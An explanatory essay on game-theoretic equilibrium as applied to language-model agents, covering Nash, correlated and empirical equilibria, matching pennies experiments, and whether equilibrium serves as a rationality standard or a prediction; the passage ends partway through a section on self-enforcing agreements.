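# Equilibrium analysis of language-model agents as a rational standard or an empirical prediction

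## Games, equilibria and language models as players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, such as auctions, price wars and tax audits, in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Its central concept is equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Economists use equilibria to advise people on how to act and to predict how they will act. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same kinds of games. Businesses have also started to delegate strategic decisions to software built on these models, so it now matters in practice what people can learn about the models by calculating equilibria.

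### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In its simplest form, a game consists of the players, the actions available to each, and a payoff function for each player. A payoff function assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions, with higher numbers for combinations that the player prefers. When outcomes depend on chance, a player ranks prospects by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

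In an experiment, a prize is the money that a combination of actions brings each subject, while a payoff reflects how much a subject cares about that money, including the other subject's share. The experimenter controls the prizes but cannot observe the payoffs, which Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, places "in the heads of the subjects". Setting payoffs equal to dollars therefore assumes that subjects are not altruistic, envious or averse to risk.

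The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, with Row's payoff first in each cell and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies. Here defection is the best response whatever the other player does, because it earns 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, even though both players would prefer mutual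 cooperation.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt has three equilibria. In one, both players hunt stag; in another, both hunt hare; and in the third, both use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's actions (a pure strategy puts all the probability on one). If each hunter goes for the stag with probability one half, hunting stag yields 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. Hunting hare always yields 1, so neither hunter can do better by changing. Without some account of how the hunters come to expect the same equilibrium, the concept gives no definite forecast. The mixed equilibrium gives some probability to all four outcomes, so no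 single round could contradict the claim that the players were in equilibrium.

Nash equilibrium assumes that players who randomize do so independently. The game theorist Robert Aumann dropped that assumption in 1974. Suppose a device draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows, then tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. The simplest such device is a coin toss that both players watch. Nachbar gives the example of two players who want to choose the same action but disagree about which: both choosing A pays them 8 and 10, both choosing B pays 10 and 8, and a mismatch pays nothing. If they play A on heads and B on tails, each averages 9. If each privately tosses a separate coin, they mismatch half the time and average 4.5. Each player chooses A half the time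 in both cases, so tallying each player's choices separately would not reveal the difference. Anything both players can see may serve the same purpose as the coin. Two copies of a language model, for example, could coordinate using the order in which a shared prompt lists the actions.

The games so far have been one-shot games, in which the players meet once. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and see what happened before, so a strategy is a plan for every possible history. Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, and each values a payoff one round later at δ times the same payoff now, with δ between 0 and 1. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ). Defecting at once yields 3 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is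 at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. This argument fails if the players know which round is last, because in that round they have no future cooperation to protect. Both therefore defect in the last round, which gives them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

The folk theorem, a family of results, generalizes the open-ended case. Sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others can force on them. Two models that cooperate in every round are therefore not in equilibrium if their prompt specifies ten rounds, but may be if it specifies no end.

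### An unequal game of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show Heads or Tails. Row wants the coins to match and Column wants them to differ. The unequal version below gives Row a larger prize for matching on Heads than on Tails.

| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. If Row plays Heads, Column wants to play Tails. Row then wants to switch to Tails, Column to Heads, and Row back to Heads. But John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, so this game must have a mixed one.

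A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, because otherwise the player would do better by dropping the worse one. Let q be the probability that Column plays Heads. Row expects 4q from Heads and 1 − q from Tails, which are equal when q = 0.2. Let p be the probability that Row plays Heads. Column wins with Heads when Row plays Tails, which has probability 1 − p, and wins with Tails when Row plays Heads, which has probability p. These are equal when p = 0.5. In the unique equilibrium, then, Row plays Heads with probability 0.5 and Column plays Heads with probability 0.2. Row's expected payoff is 0.8 and Column's is 0.5.

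Each player's equilibrium probability depends on the *other* player's payoffs, and Nachbar warns that students who do the algebra correctly often still swap the two probabilities. If the prize of 4 is replaced by any positive number X, Column's probability of Heads becomes 1/(1 + X), while Row's stays at one half. Column plays Heads half the time when X = 1, but only a tenth of the time when X = 9. A larger prize makes Heads more tempting for Row, so Column has to play Heads less often to keep Row indifferent. Row's probability stays the same because it is set to keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs have not changed.

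Most people would not expect this, and experimental subjects do not play this way. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, reanalyzed experiments in which the economist Jack Ochs had used this table with prizes of 1, 4 and 9. Row players tried to win the prize more often when it was larger. The paper also lists results for the game above with all payoffs multiplied by ten. Two groups of twelve subjects at Caltech played it, and the Row players chose the equivalent of Heads 46% of the time in one group and 64% in the other. Column players chose it 31% and 34% of the time, well above the equilibrium 20%.

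In this equilibrium, Column plays Heads 20% of the time, so Row earns 0.8 from Heads, from Tails and from every mixture of them. Row therefore gains nothing by choosing 50:50 over another mixture. The equilibrium requires 50:50 because any other mixture would give Column a reason to change strategy.

### What a language-model player is

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text; a program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model has no actions of its own, so a researcher has to supply several more parts to turn it into a player of matching pennies. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) describes these parts in unusual detail, for a game that is the running example with different payoffs. Foster took the design from *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt,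 2001), which reports experiments where human play fitted equilibrium in one version of each game and departed sharply from it after a change in the payoffs. Subtracting a constant from all of a player's payoffs and dividing them by a positive number leaves best responses unchanged. With payoffs rescaled this way, Foster's three versions are the table above with Row's prize at 1, 3 and 7 instead of 4.

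Foster's prompt presents a single simultaneous choice against "another participant", lists what both players would earn in each of the four outcomes, and labels the actions with neutral letters such as J and F. It doesn't give the equilibrium probabilities or instruct the model to randomize or maximize earnings, and no money changes hands. The numbers in such a prompt are the stated payoffs, and it is an open question whether the model in fact chooses its actions to obtain them.

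The program then samples a reply, drawing each token *i* with probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where z_i is the network's score for that token and T is the temperature, the program's main setting. Raising the temperature spreads the draws beyond the top-scoring tokens. The reply may be a single letter or pages of reasoning that end in a fixed sentence naming the choice. A parsing rule extracts the action from the reply and discards replies that name none. "The model chose Heads" is shorthand for this sequence, and the probability of Heads is the total probability of all the texts that the parser would map to Heads. The resulting probabilities over actions are formally a mixed strategy, even if no reply mentions randomizing.

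The program also controls what a player can remember. The model retains nothing between calls, so in a repeated game it has only the transcript that the program includes in each new prompt. Foster started a fresh conversation for every decision in the game, so each of the forty replies was a first encounter rather than a round of a repeated game. In a separate task with no opponent, the prompt told models to choose between two letters, picking a named one with a given probability. At a probability of one half, Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, picked the named letter 74% of the time when it could not see its earlier choices. When the prompt listed those choices, the share fell to exactly 50%, but the model mostly alternated between the letters, and each of its 48 sequences of ten decisions contained five of each.

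A language-model player, then, is a model together with its prompt, sampling settings and surrounding program, which jointly produce an action. This may look pedantic, but Foster's results for one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, show the need for it. At the largest prize, where equilibrium still puts Row at 50%, Qwen3.8 in Row's seat chose the high-prize action at these rates:

| Setting | Share choosing the high-prize action |
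|---|---|
| Immediate answer, T = 0.25 | 77% |
| Immediate answer, T = 1 | 65% |
| Written reasoning, T = 1 | 99% |
| Written reasoning with a random-number tool, T = 1 | 74% |

The network's weights were the same throughout. How often Qwen3.8 plays Heads is defined only when the other conditions that affect its choice are also fixed.

Changing the prompt may change the player for the same reason. The order in which a prompt lists two actions is not part of the game in game theory, but it is part of the input from which a language model computes every probability. When Gemma 4 answered immediately, with the middle prize and a base prize of $100, it chose the high-prize action in every reply if the prompt listed that action first and in none if the prompt listed it second, whichever of six letters labelled it. Averaged over both orders, it chose that action exactly 50% of the time, which matches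 the equilibrium frequency even though the model never mixed between the actions in either order. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys experiments, mostly on older models of the GPT-4 generation, in which framing, the player's position and the payoffs all shifted choices.

Under this definition, any change of wording could make a new player, so what we learn from one prompt need not hold for the next. We have to measure how far results carry over, and sometimes they carry over well. When Gemma 4 wrote out its reasoning, its choice in that same case hardly depended on the order or the letters, and it took the high-prize action in at least 97.5% of replies to each of the twelve versions of the prompt.

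### A frequency of 72%

Suppose a language model plays as Row in the running example in 100 separate conversations, all with the same prompt, and chooses Heads in 72 of them. The expected number in equilibrium is 50. A fair coin tossed 100 times would land heads at least 72 times with a probability of less than one in ten thousand, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The result could mean that the model made a mistake, that the theory is wrong, or that the model was playing a different game.

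Whether Row erred by playing Heads 72% of the time depends on the opponent. If Column plays Heads at the equilibrium rate of 20%, Row's expected payoff is 0.8 with any mixture. If Column had learned Row's 72% rate, Column would always play Tails, and Row's expected payoff would drop to 0.28. If Column tossed a fair coin, Row's expected payoff would be 2 from Heads and 0.5 from Tails, so Row should have played Heads more often.

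Whether the theory has failed depends on how it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes a prescriptive use of solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium, as recommendations, from a predictive use, as descriptions of what players will actually do. Players can ignore a recommendation without showing that it is wrong. But the observed rate of 72 in a hundred contradicts a forecast of 50%, at least for this player. Competing models that predict a rate above one half for Row include quantal response equilibrium, which allows for noisy choice, and level-k models, which limit how many steps ahead a player reasons.

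Row could play Heads 72% of the time in equilibrium if the models are in effect playing a different game, one in which Column also values Row's earnings. Giving Row unusual tastes would not produce this figure, because as long as both players mix, Row's payoffs determine only Column's probabilities. Suppose Column values each unit that Row earns at w units of its own, and let p be Row's probability of Heads. Column then expects 4wp + (1 − p) from Heads and p + w(1 − p) from Tails, and is indifferent when p = (1 − w)/(2 − 5w). With w at about 0.17, p is 72%. Some concern for the other player's earnings is plausible in these models. Foster read fifteen replies in which Claude Haiku 5.5 or Gemma 4, playing as Column, chose the action that gives Row a chance at the large prize, and all fifteen gave joint earnings as the reason. However, joint earnings usually served only to break a tie, which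 is weaker than a steady weight of 0.17, and the reason a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a prediction may fail because of a fault in the theory, in the payoff table, or in the story that connects the table to a real situation. The 72 plays of Heads can count as a mistake, as evidence against a forecast, or as correct play of a game that nobody wrote down. Which reading is right depends partly on what the person who calculated the 50% meant by it.

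## What a statement about equilibrium can assert

The person who calculated the 50% could have meant at least six different things by it. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose a research team has two language-model agents play 100 different games, once each. Every game has two actions per player and exactly one Nash equilibrium, which is in pure strategies. The team reports that the agents reached equilibrium in 40% of games. Two players who chose their actions by tossing fair coins would reach it in 25% of games on average.

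In *Philosophy of Game Theory*, Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen (2010) name three possible purposes of game theory: to recommend rational choices, to predict behaviour, or to provide an abstract framework for understanding interaction. Work on language models needs finer distinctions, because a recommendation may be used to grade players or to help one of them. Engineers also use equilibria to check whether a system is stable and to decide how to build it.

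### Six readings of one result

An equilibrium can serve as a *standard of rationality*, describing how players would act if they were rational and expected the same of each other. Any departure from it then counts as the players' error. Only an argument can refute such a standard, for instance by showing that a rational player could have good reason to act differently. By this standard, at least one agent was at fault in 60 of the team's games. We can't tell from this total how often each agent was at fault. If both chose their equilibrium action equally often and independently, each did so about 63% of the time, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. In most of the 60 games, only one of the two would then have departed from equilibrium.

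*Advice to one player* has to work against the opponents that the player will actually meet, so it is bad advice if another strategy earns more against them. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, describes newspaper contests in which each reader picked a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average won. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero, but zero never won. Some readers worked out the equilibrium and still picked a higher number, because they correctly expected that others would not pick zero. The team's 40% is a similar warning. Suppose that in one of the games, Row's equilibrium action pays 3 if Column also plays its equilibrium action and nothing otherwise, while Row's other action always pays 2. If Column plays its equilibrium action 63% of the time, Row's equilibrium action earns 1.9 on average, so Row should choose the other action.

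As a *forecast*, an equilibrium is a claim about what particular players will do in given conditions. If the forecast is wrong 60 times in 100, these agents don't always play the equilibrium. A weaker claim may still hold, since being right 40% of the time is better than random guessing and every rival theory might do worse. Economists usually call the standard of rationality normative and the forecast descriptive, or positive.

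A *test of stability* checks only whether a combination of strategies is an equilibrium. The combination fails if any single player could gain by changing strategy alone, which an analyst can work out from the payoffs without watching anyone play. In 60 of the games, at least one agent could have done better by switching and might have done so given the chance. A possible gain of one cent counts the same as a gain of a thousand dollars. The test also doesn't show how the agents reached equilibrium in the other 40 games or whether they would return to it after a disturbance.

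An equilibrium is a *target for design* when the designer of an auction or a trading platform chooses rules that make a desirable outcome an equilibrium. The design fails if participants end up somewhere else, perhaps at a worse equilibrium that the designer overlooked, or if the intended outcome turns out to be harmful. A designer can't interpret the 40% without knowing which outcomes were equilibria. If the games were all prisoner's dilemmas, the agents defected together in 40 of them, and a designer who wanted cooperation would have preferred that they never did so.

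### Rubinstein's analysis of concepts

For the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the team's result would be largely irrelevant. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), he treats the theory as an *analysis of concepts*, an abstract inquiry into the ideas people use when they reason about conflict, "and not as an attempt to predict behavior". A model can still be bad on this view, because it may misrepresent how the people involved see their situation or use a concept inconsistently.

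Rubinstein argues that game theorists use the word "strategy" inconsistently. In a game with several moves, they require a strategy to name an action for every point where the player might have to choose, including points that the strategy itself rules out. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen give the example of a dieter who can walk home past a bakery or take a detour. A strategy of taking the detour must still specify whether the dieter would buy a bun at the bakery, though an ordinary plan for getting home would not. Rubinstein suggests that this part of the strategy describes what the baker believes about the dieter.

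In a later lecture, *A theorist's view of experiments*, Rubinstein (2001) calls it "hopeless and, more importantly, pointless" to test the predictions of economic models, and says experiments should test whether the models' assumptions about reasoning are plausible. Rubinstein's example is John Nash's theory of bargaining, which selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' utilities, measured from what each gets if talks fail. Rubinstein thinks it would take a miracle for this formula to predict real bargains, but it can be restated as an exchange of arguments. If two people are dividing $100, care only about their expected dollars and get nothing if talks fail, Nash's solution is $50 each. If one of them demands $60 and threatens to risk a breakdown, the gamble is worthwhile at any risk up to one in six. The other, who would be left with $40, would hold out for $50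 at any risk up to one in five, and can therefore answer every such threat. When the starting split is unequal, the person with the smaller share can always find a threat that the other cannot answer in this way. Rubinstein would like experimenters to test whether people accept this kind of argument.

On this view, the written reasoning of the team's agents would be more interesting than their score, subject to the earlier doubt about whether that reasoning produces their choices. Rubinstein also distrusts equilibrium as advice and suspected that a course in game theory made students reason worse, but a before-and-after test on students in Tel Aviv was inconclusive. If he is right about what equilibrium means, data that conflict with it don't count against game theory, but equilibrium also gives no reason to expect anything of a market full of AI agents.

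### The confusion of is and ought

Most people who use game theory want more from it than Rubinstein does, and they often move from one reading to another without noticing. In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that research on decision making often confuses normative statements with positive ones, and that poor methods of validating models let the confusion persist. A theorist can then call equilibrium a forecast when it fits the data and a standard when it doesn't, and so never has to give it up.

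The philosopher Isaac Levi argues in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that rationality requires players to maximize expected utility given the probabilities they assign to the other players' moves, but that no norm of rationality dictates those probabilities. Levi treats the other players' rationality, and their beliefs about a player's own rationality, as factual questions that the player should judge using all the available evidence.

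In the unequal game of matching pennies, Row wins 4 for matching on Heads and 1 for matching on Tails. The Column players at Caltech chose Heads about a third of the time. On this view, a Row player who knew that and wanted the highest average winnings should always have played Heads, which would have earned about 1.33 a round, compared with about 0.67 for Tails. This advice doesn't depend on Row's equilibrium strategy, which is to play Heads half the time.

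The game theorist John Harsanyi had already answered an earlier paper by the pair in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). Harsanyi argued that normative solution concepts describe rational action among players who expect each other to act rationally, so players who reject these concepts ignore the information that their opponents are rational. He added that the concepts can help players form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational. This is a good reply when players know that their opponents are rational, but an experimenter testing whether a language model plays rationally cannot start by assuming that it does.

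### Five agendas for research on learning

Computer scientists later ran into the same problem with programs that learn alongside other learning programs. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) concluded that researchers in this field were pursuing five different aims, often without stating them, which made their results hard to compare.

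| Agenda | Question | Role of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning rule calculate properties of a game? | Often the thing to calculate |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organizations learn among other learners? | A possible outcome, to check against data |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other? | The criterion itself |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should controllers that share a goal learn? | Rarely any, since they are not free to deviate |
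| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn so as to earn a high reward against a given class of opponents? | Not a goal in itself |

"Normative" has an unusual meaning in this table, and Shoham and colleagues chose the word "for lack of a better term". They treat each learning rule as a strategy for the whole repeated game and ask whether any player would gain by switching to another rule. Two programs that always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma pass this test because neither could do better by changing alone, but this does not imply that programs ought to be written that way. Questions about how an agent should learn belong to the two prescriptive agendas.

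In the same paper, Shoham and colleagues warn against relying on equilibrium as a forecast or as advice in complex games. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each throw with probability one third. This strategy breaks even on average against every opponent, so it cannot exploit anyone's habits, and they report that the winners of the world championships never play it. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that we should look at whether the entrants as a whole resemble an equilibrium, not at how the winners play. The entrants could resemble one even if each followed a fixed rule, provided that no other strategy did better on average against the field. The two claims are compatible, because the winners' play is evidence about equilibrium as advice and the field's play is evidence about equilibrium as a forecast.

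Fudenberg and Levine wrote that economists are interested first in description and prediction, especially in predicting when play in a game will come to look like an equilibrium. They saw little value in the agenda labelled normative, because it begs that question by assuming that the learning rules start out in equilibrium with each other. But they did value research on how a single agent should learn. Such research can yield advice, and the rules it finds to work well may also be the ones people use, since people have had a long time to develop ways of learning in games.

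Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, took up the descriptive agenda and measured how well equilibrium predicts behaviour. Their measure, the equivalent number of observations, is roughly the number of pairs of subjects one would have to watch before their average behaviour predicted a new pair as well as the model does. In ten randomly selected games in which the players' payoffs always added up to the same total, equilibrium scored 1.17, so it predicted better than watching one pair but worse than watching two. A simple learning model, with parameters taken from a separate study of individual decisions, scored 16.7. A forecast can therefore be wrong in every game and still have some predictive value, although equilibrium had little in these games.

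Erev and Roth also show why a forecast has to specify who plays whom. In one prisoner's dilemma, subjects who kept the same partner for 300 rounds cooperated 65% of the time in the last 50 rounds. Among subjects who drew a new partner from a group of four after each round, cooperation had fallen to 15%.

In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) doubted that game theory was the right frame for many of these problems. In simulated robot soccer, 22 players make decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. This is formally a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding an equilibrium with the methods then available. The US government's spectrum auctions are a famous success of game-theoretic design, but Stone pointed out that their designers had to simplify the situation and that bidders repeatedly found ways to exploit the result, so an equilibrium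 of the simplified game was a poor target for bidders in the real one.

### Weibull's empirical equilibrium hypothesis

An experimenter who treats equilibrium as a forecast must also decide what would refute it, and Weibull argues that most experiments have not done this. In Weibull's example, a proposer can split a sum of money equally or offer the responder only 10%. The responder can accept or reject the unequal offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing. If both care only about their own money, the responder will accept, so the proposer should make the unequal offer. In experiments with similar rules, many proposers offer a sizable share, and researchers at first took this as a violation of equilibrium.

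Weibull counts five assumptions behind the forecast. The responder prefers 10% to nothing and acts on that preference; the proposer believes both of these things, prefers 90% to 50%, and acts accordingly. The experiments show only that at least one of these assumptions is false. If responders prefer nothing to an insulting offer, equilibrium predicts the equal split, and the same data support the theory. Each player can rank the three possible outcomes in six ways, so one set of rules may correspond to any of 36 games.

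This defence could make the forecast impossible to refute, because some set of preferences will fit almost any behaviour. Weibull therefore proposes a hypothesis that relies on what an experimenter can observe. Subjects play the same role many times against randomly drawn opponents. After some rounds for learning, the experimenter records further rounds and continues the test only if the overall frequencies of play have settled. All subjects then learn these frequencies and choose a strategy for one more round. Finally, the experimenter measures each subject's preferences, or restricts them to a stated class.

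Play is in *empirical equilibrium* if each subject's final strategy is a best response to some expectation close to the observed frequencies, and if the final strategies together nearly reproduce those frequencies. Weibull's empirical equilibrium hypothesis is that this holds, within a distance ε, for at least a fraction δ of the subjects. If an experimenter fixes ε and δ in advance, data can refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis does not require subjects to know anything about each other's preferences or rationality.

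Suppose subjects play matching pennies under this procedure, and the Column players settle on Heads a third of the time. If a Row subject wants the highest average winnings, choosing Tails counts against the hypothesis. The same choice does not count against it if the subject is cautious and values a prize of *x* at √*x*, because Heads is then worth 2 a third of the time and Tails is worth 1 two thirds of the time, so the two have equal expected value. The experimenter needs the final step to tell these subjects apart.

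### Which reading papers on language models adopt

Some recent papers on language models state how they use equilibrium, while in others it can be inferred from the wording. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses equilibrium as a standard of rationality. Its benchmark grades models by how close their play is to equilibrium, so a model that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma gets a high mark. Under the separate heading of collective rationality, it grades an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma by how efficient the outcome is. A model that always cooperated with its copies would get the lowest mark in the one-shot game and the highest in the repeated one. These marks do not contradict each other, because cooperation can be an equilibrium when there is no last round, but "rational" means equilibrium play in the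 one-shot game and efficient play in the repeated one.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, treat equilibrium as a forecast. In a bluffing game, they estimated each model's rate of bluffing from part of the data and used it to predict the rest. These predictions were at least as accurate as those from every equilibrium they tested. The paper also corrects an error in its first release, which gave the equilibrium rate of bluffing as 0.340 because it used a simplified game whose payoffs differed from the ones the models saw. The correct rate, for players holding low numbers, is two thirds. An error like this does more damage under the normative reading, because researchers grade models wrongly with no failed forecast to prompt them to recheck the calculation.

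*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also treats equilibrium as a prediction, since it examines whether agents would converge to one. It reports that they tend to cooperate when given the opportunity. Whether this contradicts the prediction depends on whether the predicted equilibrium is for a single round or for repeated play.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), in which models play stakeholders in environmental policy, is unusually explicit that it uses Nash equilibrium as a diagnostic of whether behaviour fits the incentives, not as a measure of whether behaviour is optimal or desirable. This use adds to the stability reading the claim that agents who reason about payoffs will end up in equilibrium. But neither reasoning about payoffs nor being in equilibrium reliably implies the other. Two agents that reason well about a stag hunt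 may still fail to coordinate if one expects stag and the other expects hare. An agent playing an activist may act out the role without considering the payoffs and still reach an equilibrium because the payoffs happen to reward activism.

*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium as a pair of prompts in which neither side would gain by rewriting its own prompt. This definition is conceptual analysis, and it yields a prediction only when combined with the claim that people who write prompts will arrive at such a pair.

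Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, calls Nash equilibrium a natural benchmark for the stability of markets run by AI agents, and proves that agents with certain reasoning abilities eventually come close to one. In the introduction, Kang also treats settling into a stable pattern as what matters for prediction, and calls falling short of the benchmark a "game-theoretic failure", which implies a standard. The theorem does not support all of these uses equally, because sellers that settle into a stable pattern of high prices meet the benchmark even though the outcome is bad for their customers.

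In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) explicitly present the equilibrium of a population of language models as both a prediction and a tool of governance. Its use in governance depends on the prediction being right, because a regulator who changes a platform's incentives to move the equilibrium will not get the intended result if the models do not follow it. Wang and colleagues base the prediction on stability, but stability only gives agents a reason to stay at an equilibrium they have already reached. Predicting that they will reach it requires separate evidence.

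## Whether rational agents should play an equilibrium

One reason to expect agents to reach an equilibrium would be that they are rational. If rational players who understand a game always end up in equilibrium, then equilibrium is a standard of rationality and also a forecast for any agents that meet the standard. The argument runs as follows:

Premise 1: Each player chooses a best response to what they expect the others to do.

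Premise 2: Each player knows everyone's payoffs and knows that the others are rational.

Premise 3: From this knowledge, each player can work out what the others will do.

Premise 4: The expectations that players form in this way are correct.

Conclusion: Each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, so the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Premise 1 is what economists usually mean by rationality. The problem is Premise 3, because a player can know that another player is rational and what their payoffs are, and still be unable to predict what that player will do.

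John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, suggested a way around this. Suppose that a complete theory of rational play exists, that it recommends one strategy to each player, and that everybody knows it. The recommended strategies must then form an equilibrium, because otherwise someone who knew the theory would gain by departing from it. But this assumes that rationality singles out one strategy for each player. If a correct theory permits several, the players could all follow it and still fail to play an equilibrium.

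### What players would have to know

Some conclusions about rational play require little knowledge. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Defection strictly dominates cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so a rational player who knows their own payoffs will defect whatever they believe about the other player.

Other games require players to reason about each other. The game below is a rearranged version of an example from Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

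| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 1 |
| **Middle** | 2, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |

Top strictly dominates Bottom, so a rational Row will not play Bottom. Column has no dominated action at first, since Right is the best response to Bottom. But a Column player who knows that Row is rational can rule out Bottom, and Centre then gives Column a higher payoff than Right in both remaining rows. A Row player who knows that Column has reasoned this far can rule out Right, after which Top always gives Row a higher payoff than Middle. Column can follow that step too and play Centre, which leads to Top and Centre, the game's only equilibrium. Each step requires another layer of knowledge about what the other player knows, and in a long chain a small doubt at any layer may stop the reasoning.

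Players have common knowledge of a fact if they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. Common knowledge of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality implies only that players choose *rationalizable* strategies, which need not form an equilibrium. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others' play, under which the others also play best responses to beliefs of this kind.

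In the unequal game of matching pennies, this does not rule out any action. Row might play Heads expecting Heads from Column. Column might play Heads expecting Tails from Row, Row might play Tails expecting Tails from Column, and Column might play Tails expecting Heads from Row. This returns to Row playing Heads, so every action is rationalizable, and Row could play Heads in all 100 conversations and still be rational. Hunters who fail to coordinate in the stag hunt may likewise both be rational and know it, since each may have made a best response to a wrong expectation.

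In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what else the players would have to know. The last three rows of this table list their conditions.

| Solution concept | Payoffs | Rationality | Others' choices or beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Players know their own | Players are rational | Nothing |
| Repeated elimination of dominated actions | One layer of knowledge per step | One layer of knowledge per step | Nothing |
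| Rationalizability | Common knowledge | Common knowledge | Nothing |
| Nash equilibrium, pure strategies | Players know their own | Players are rational | Players know each other's choices |
| Nash equilibrium, mixed, two players | Players know both | Players know that both are rational | Players know each other's beliefs |
| Nash equilibrium, mixed, three or more players | Players know all | Players know that all are rational | Common knowledge of beliefs, and a common prior |

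The condition for pure strategies is almost the definition of equilibrium, because rational players who know the others' choices will choose best responses. For mixed strategies, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that each player picks a definite action and that the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about it. Suppose Row knows Column's payoffs, Column's rationality and what Column believes about Row. Then any action that Row thinks Column might take must be a best response to Column's belief. If Column knows the same things about Row, any action that Column thinks Row might take must likewise be a best response to Row's belief, so the two beliefs form an equilibrium.

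On this reading, the 50% in the running example is how likely Column thinks Heads is, and Row need not toss a coin. If Row plays Heads 72 times in 100, that conflicts with the equilibrium only if Column knew or could have predicted it.

With three players, even agreement about each player's behaviour does not guarantee an equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two people play matching pennies while a third, Matt, chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium the coins are fair and independent, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. But Matt may think that each coin is fair and also that they match three times in four, perhaps because the two players think alike. The bet is then worth 2.25 and Matt rationally takes it. His belief would be quite reasonable if the two players were copies of one language model.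 To exclude these cases, Aumann and Brandenburger assume a common prior, which means that players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information.

To show how one player could come to know what another believes, Aumann and Brandenburger imagine a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what the salesman expects. They add that they "don't want to make too much of it". A language-model player might be in a similar position if both prompts contained the same record of earlier play, but a prompt with only a payoff table would not give it that knowledge. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players can also reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little. But that is no reason to expect them to, and defenders of equilibrium have looked for other ways players could come to know each other's choices.

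### Self-enforcing agreements

Players who can talk before the game might agree on an equilibrium. If each expects the other to keep the agreement, each does best by keeping it, so they don't need anyone else to enforce it.

Robert Aumann had doubts about this defence as well. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, sets out the game that Aumann used in 1990 to express them:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
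|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

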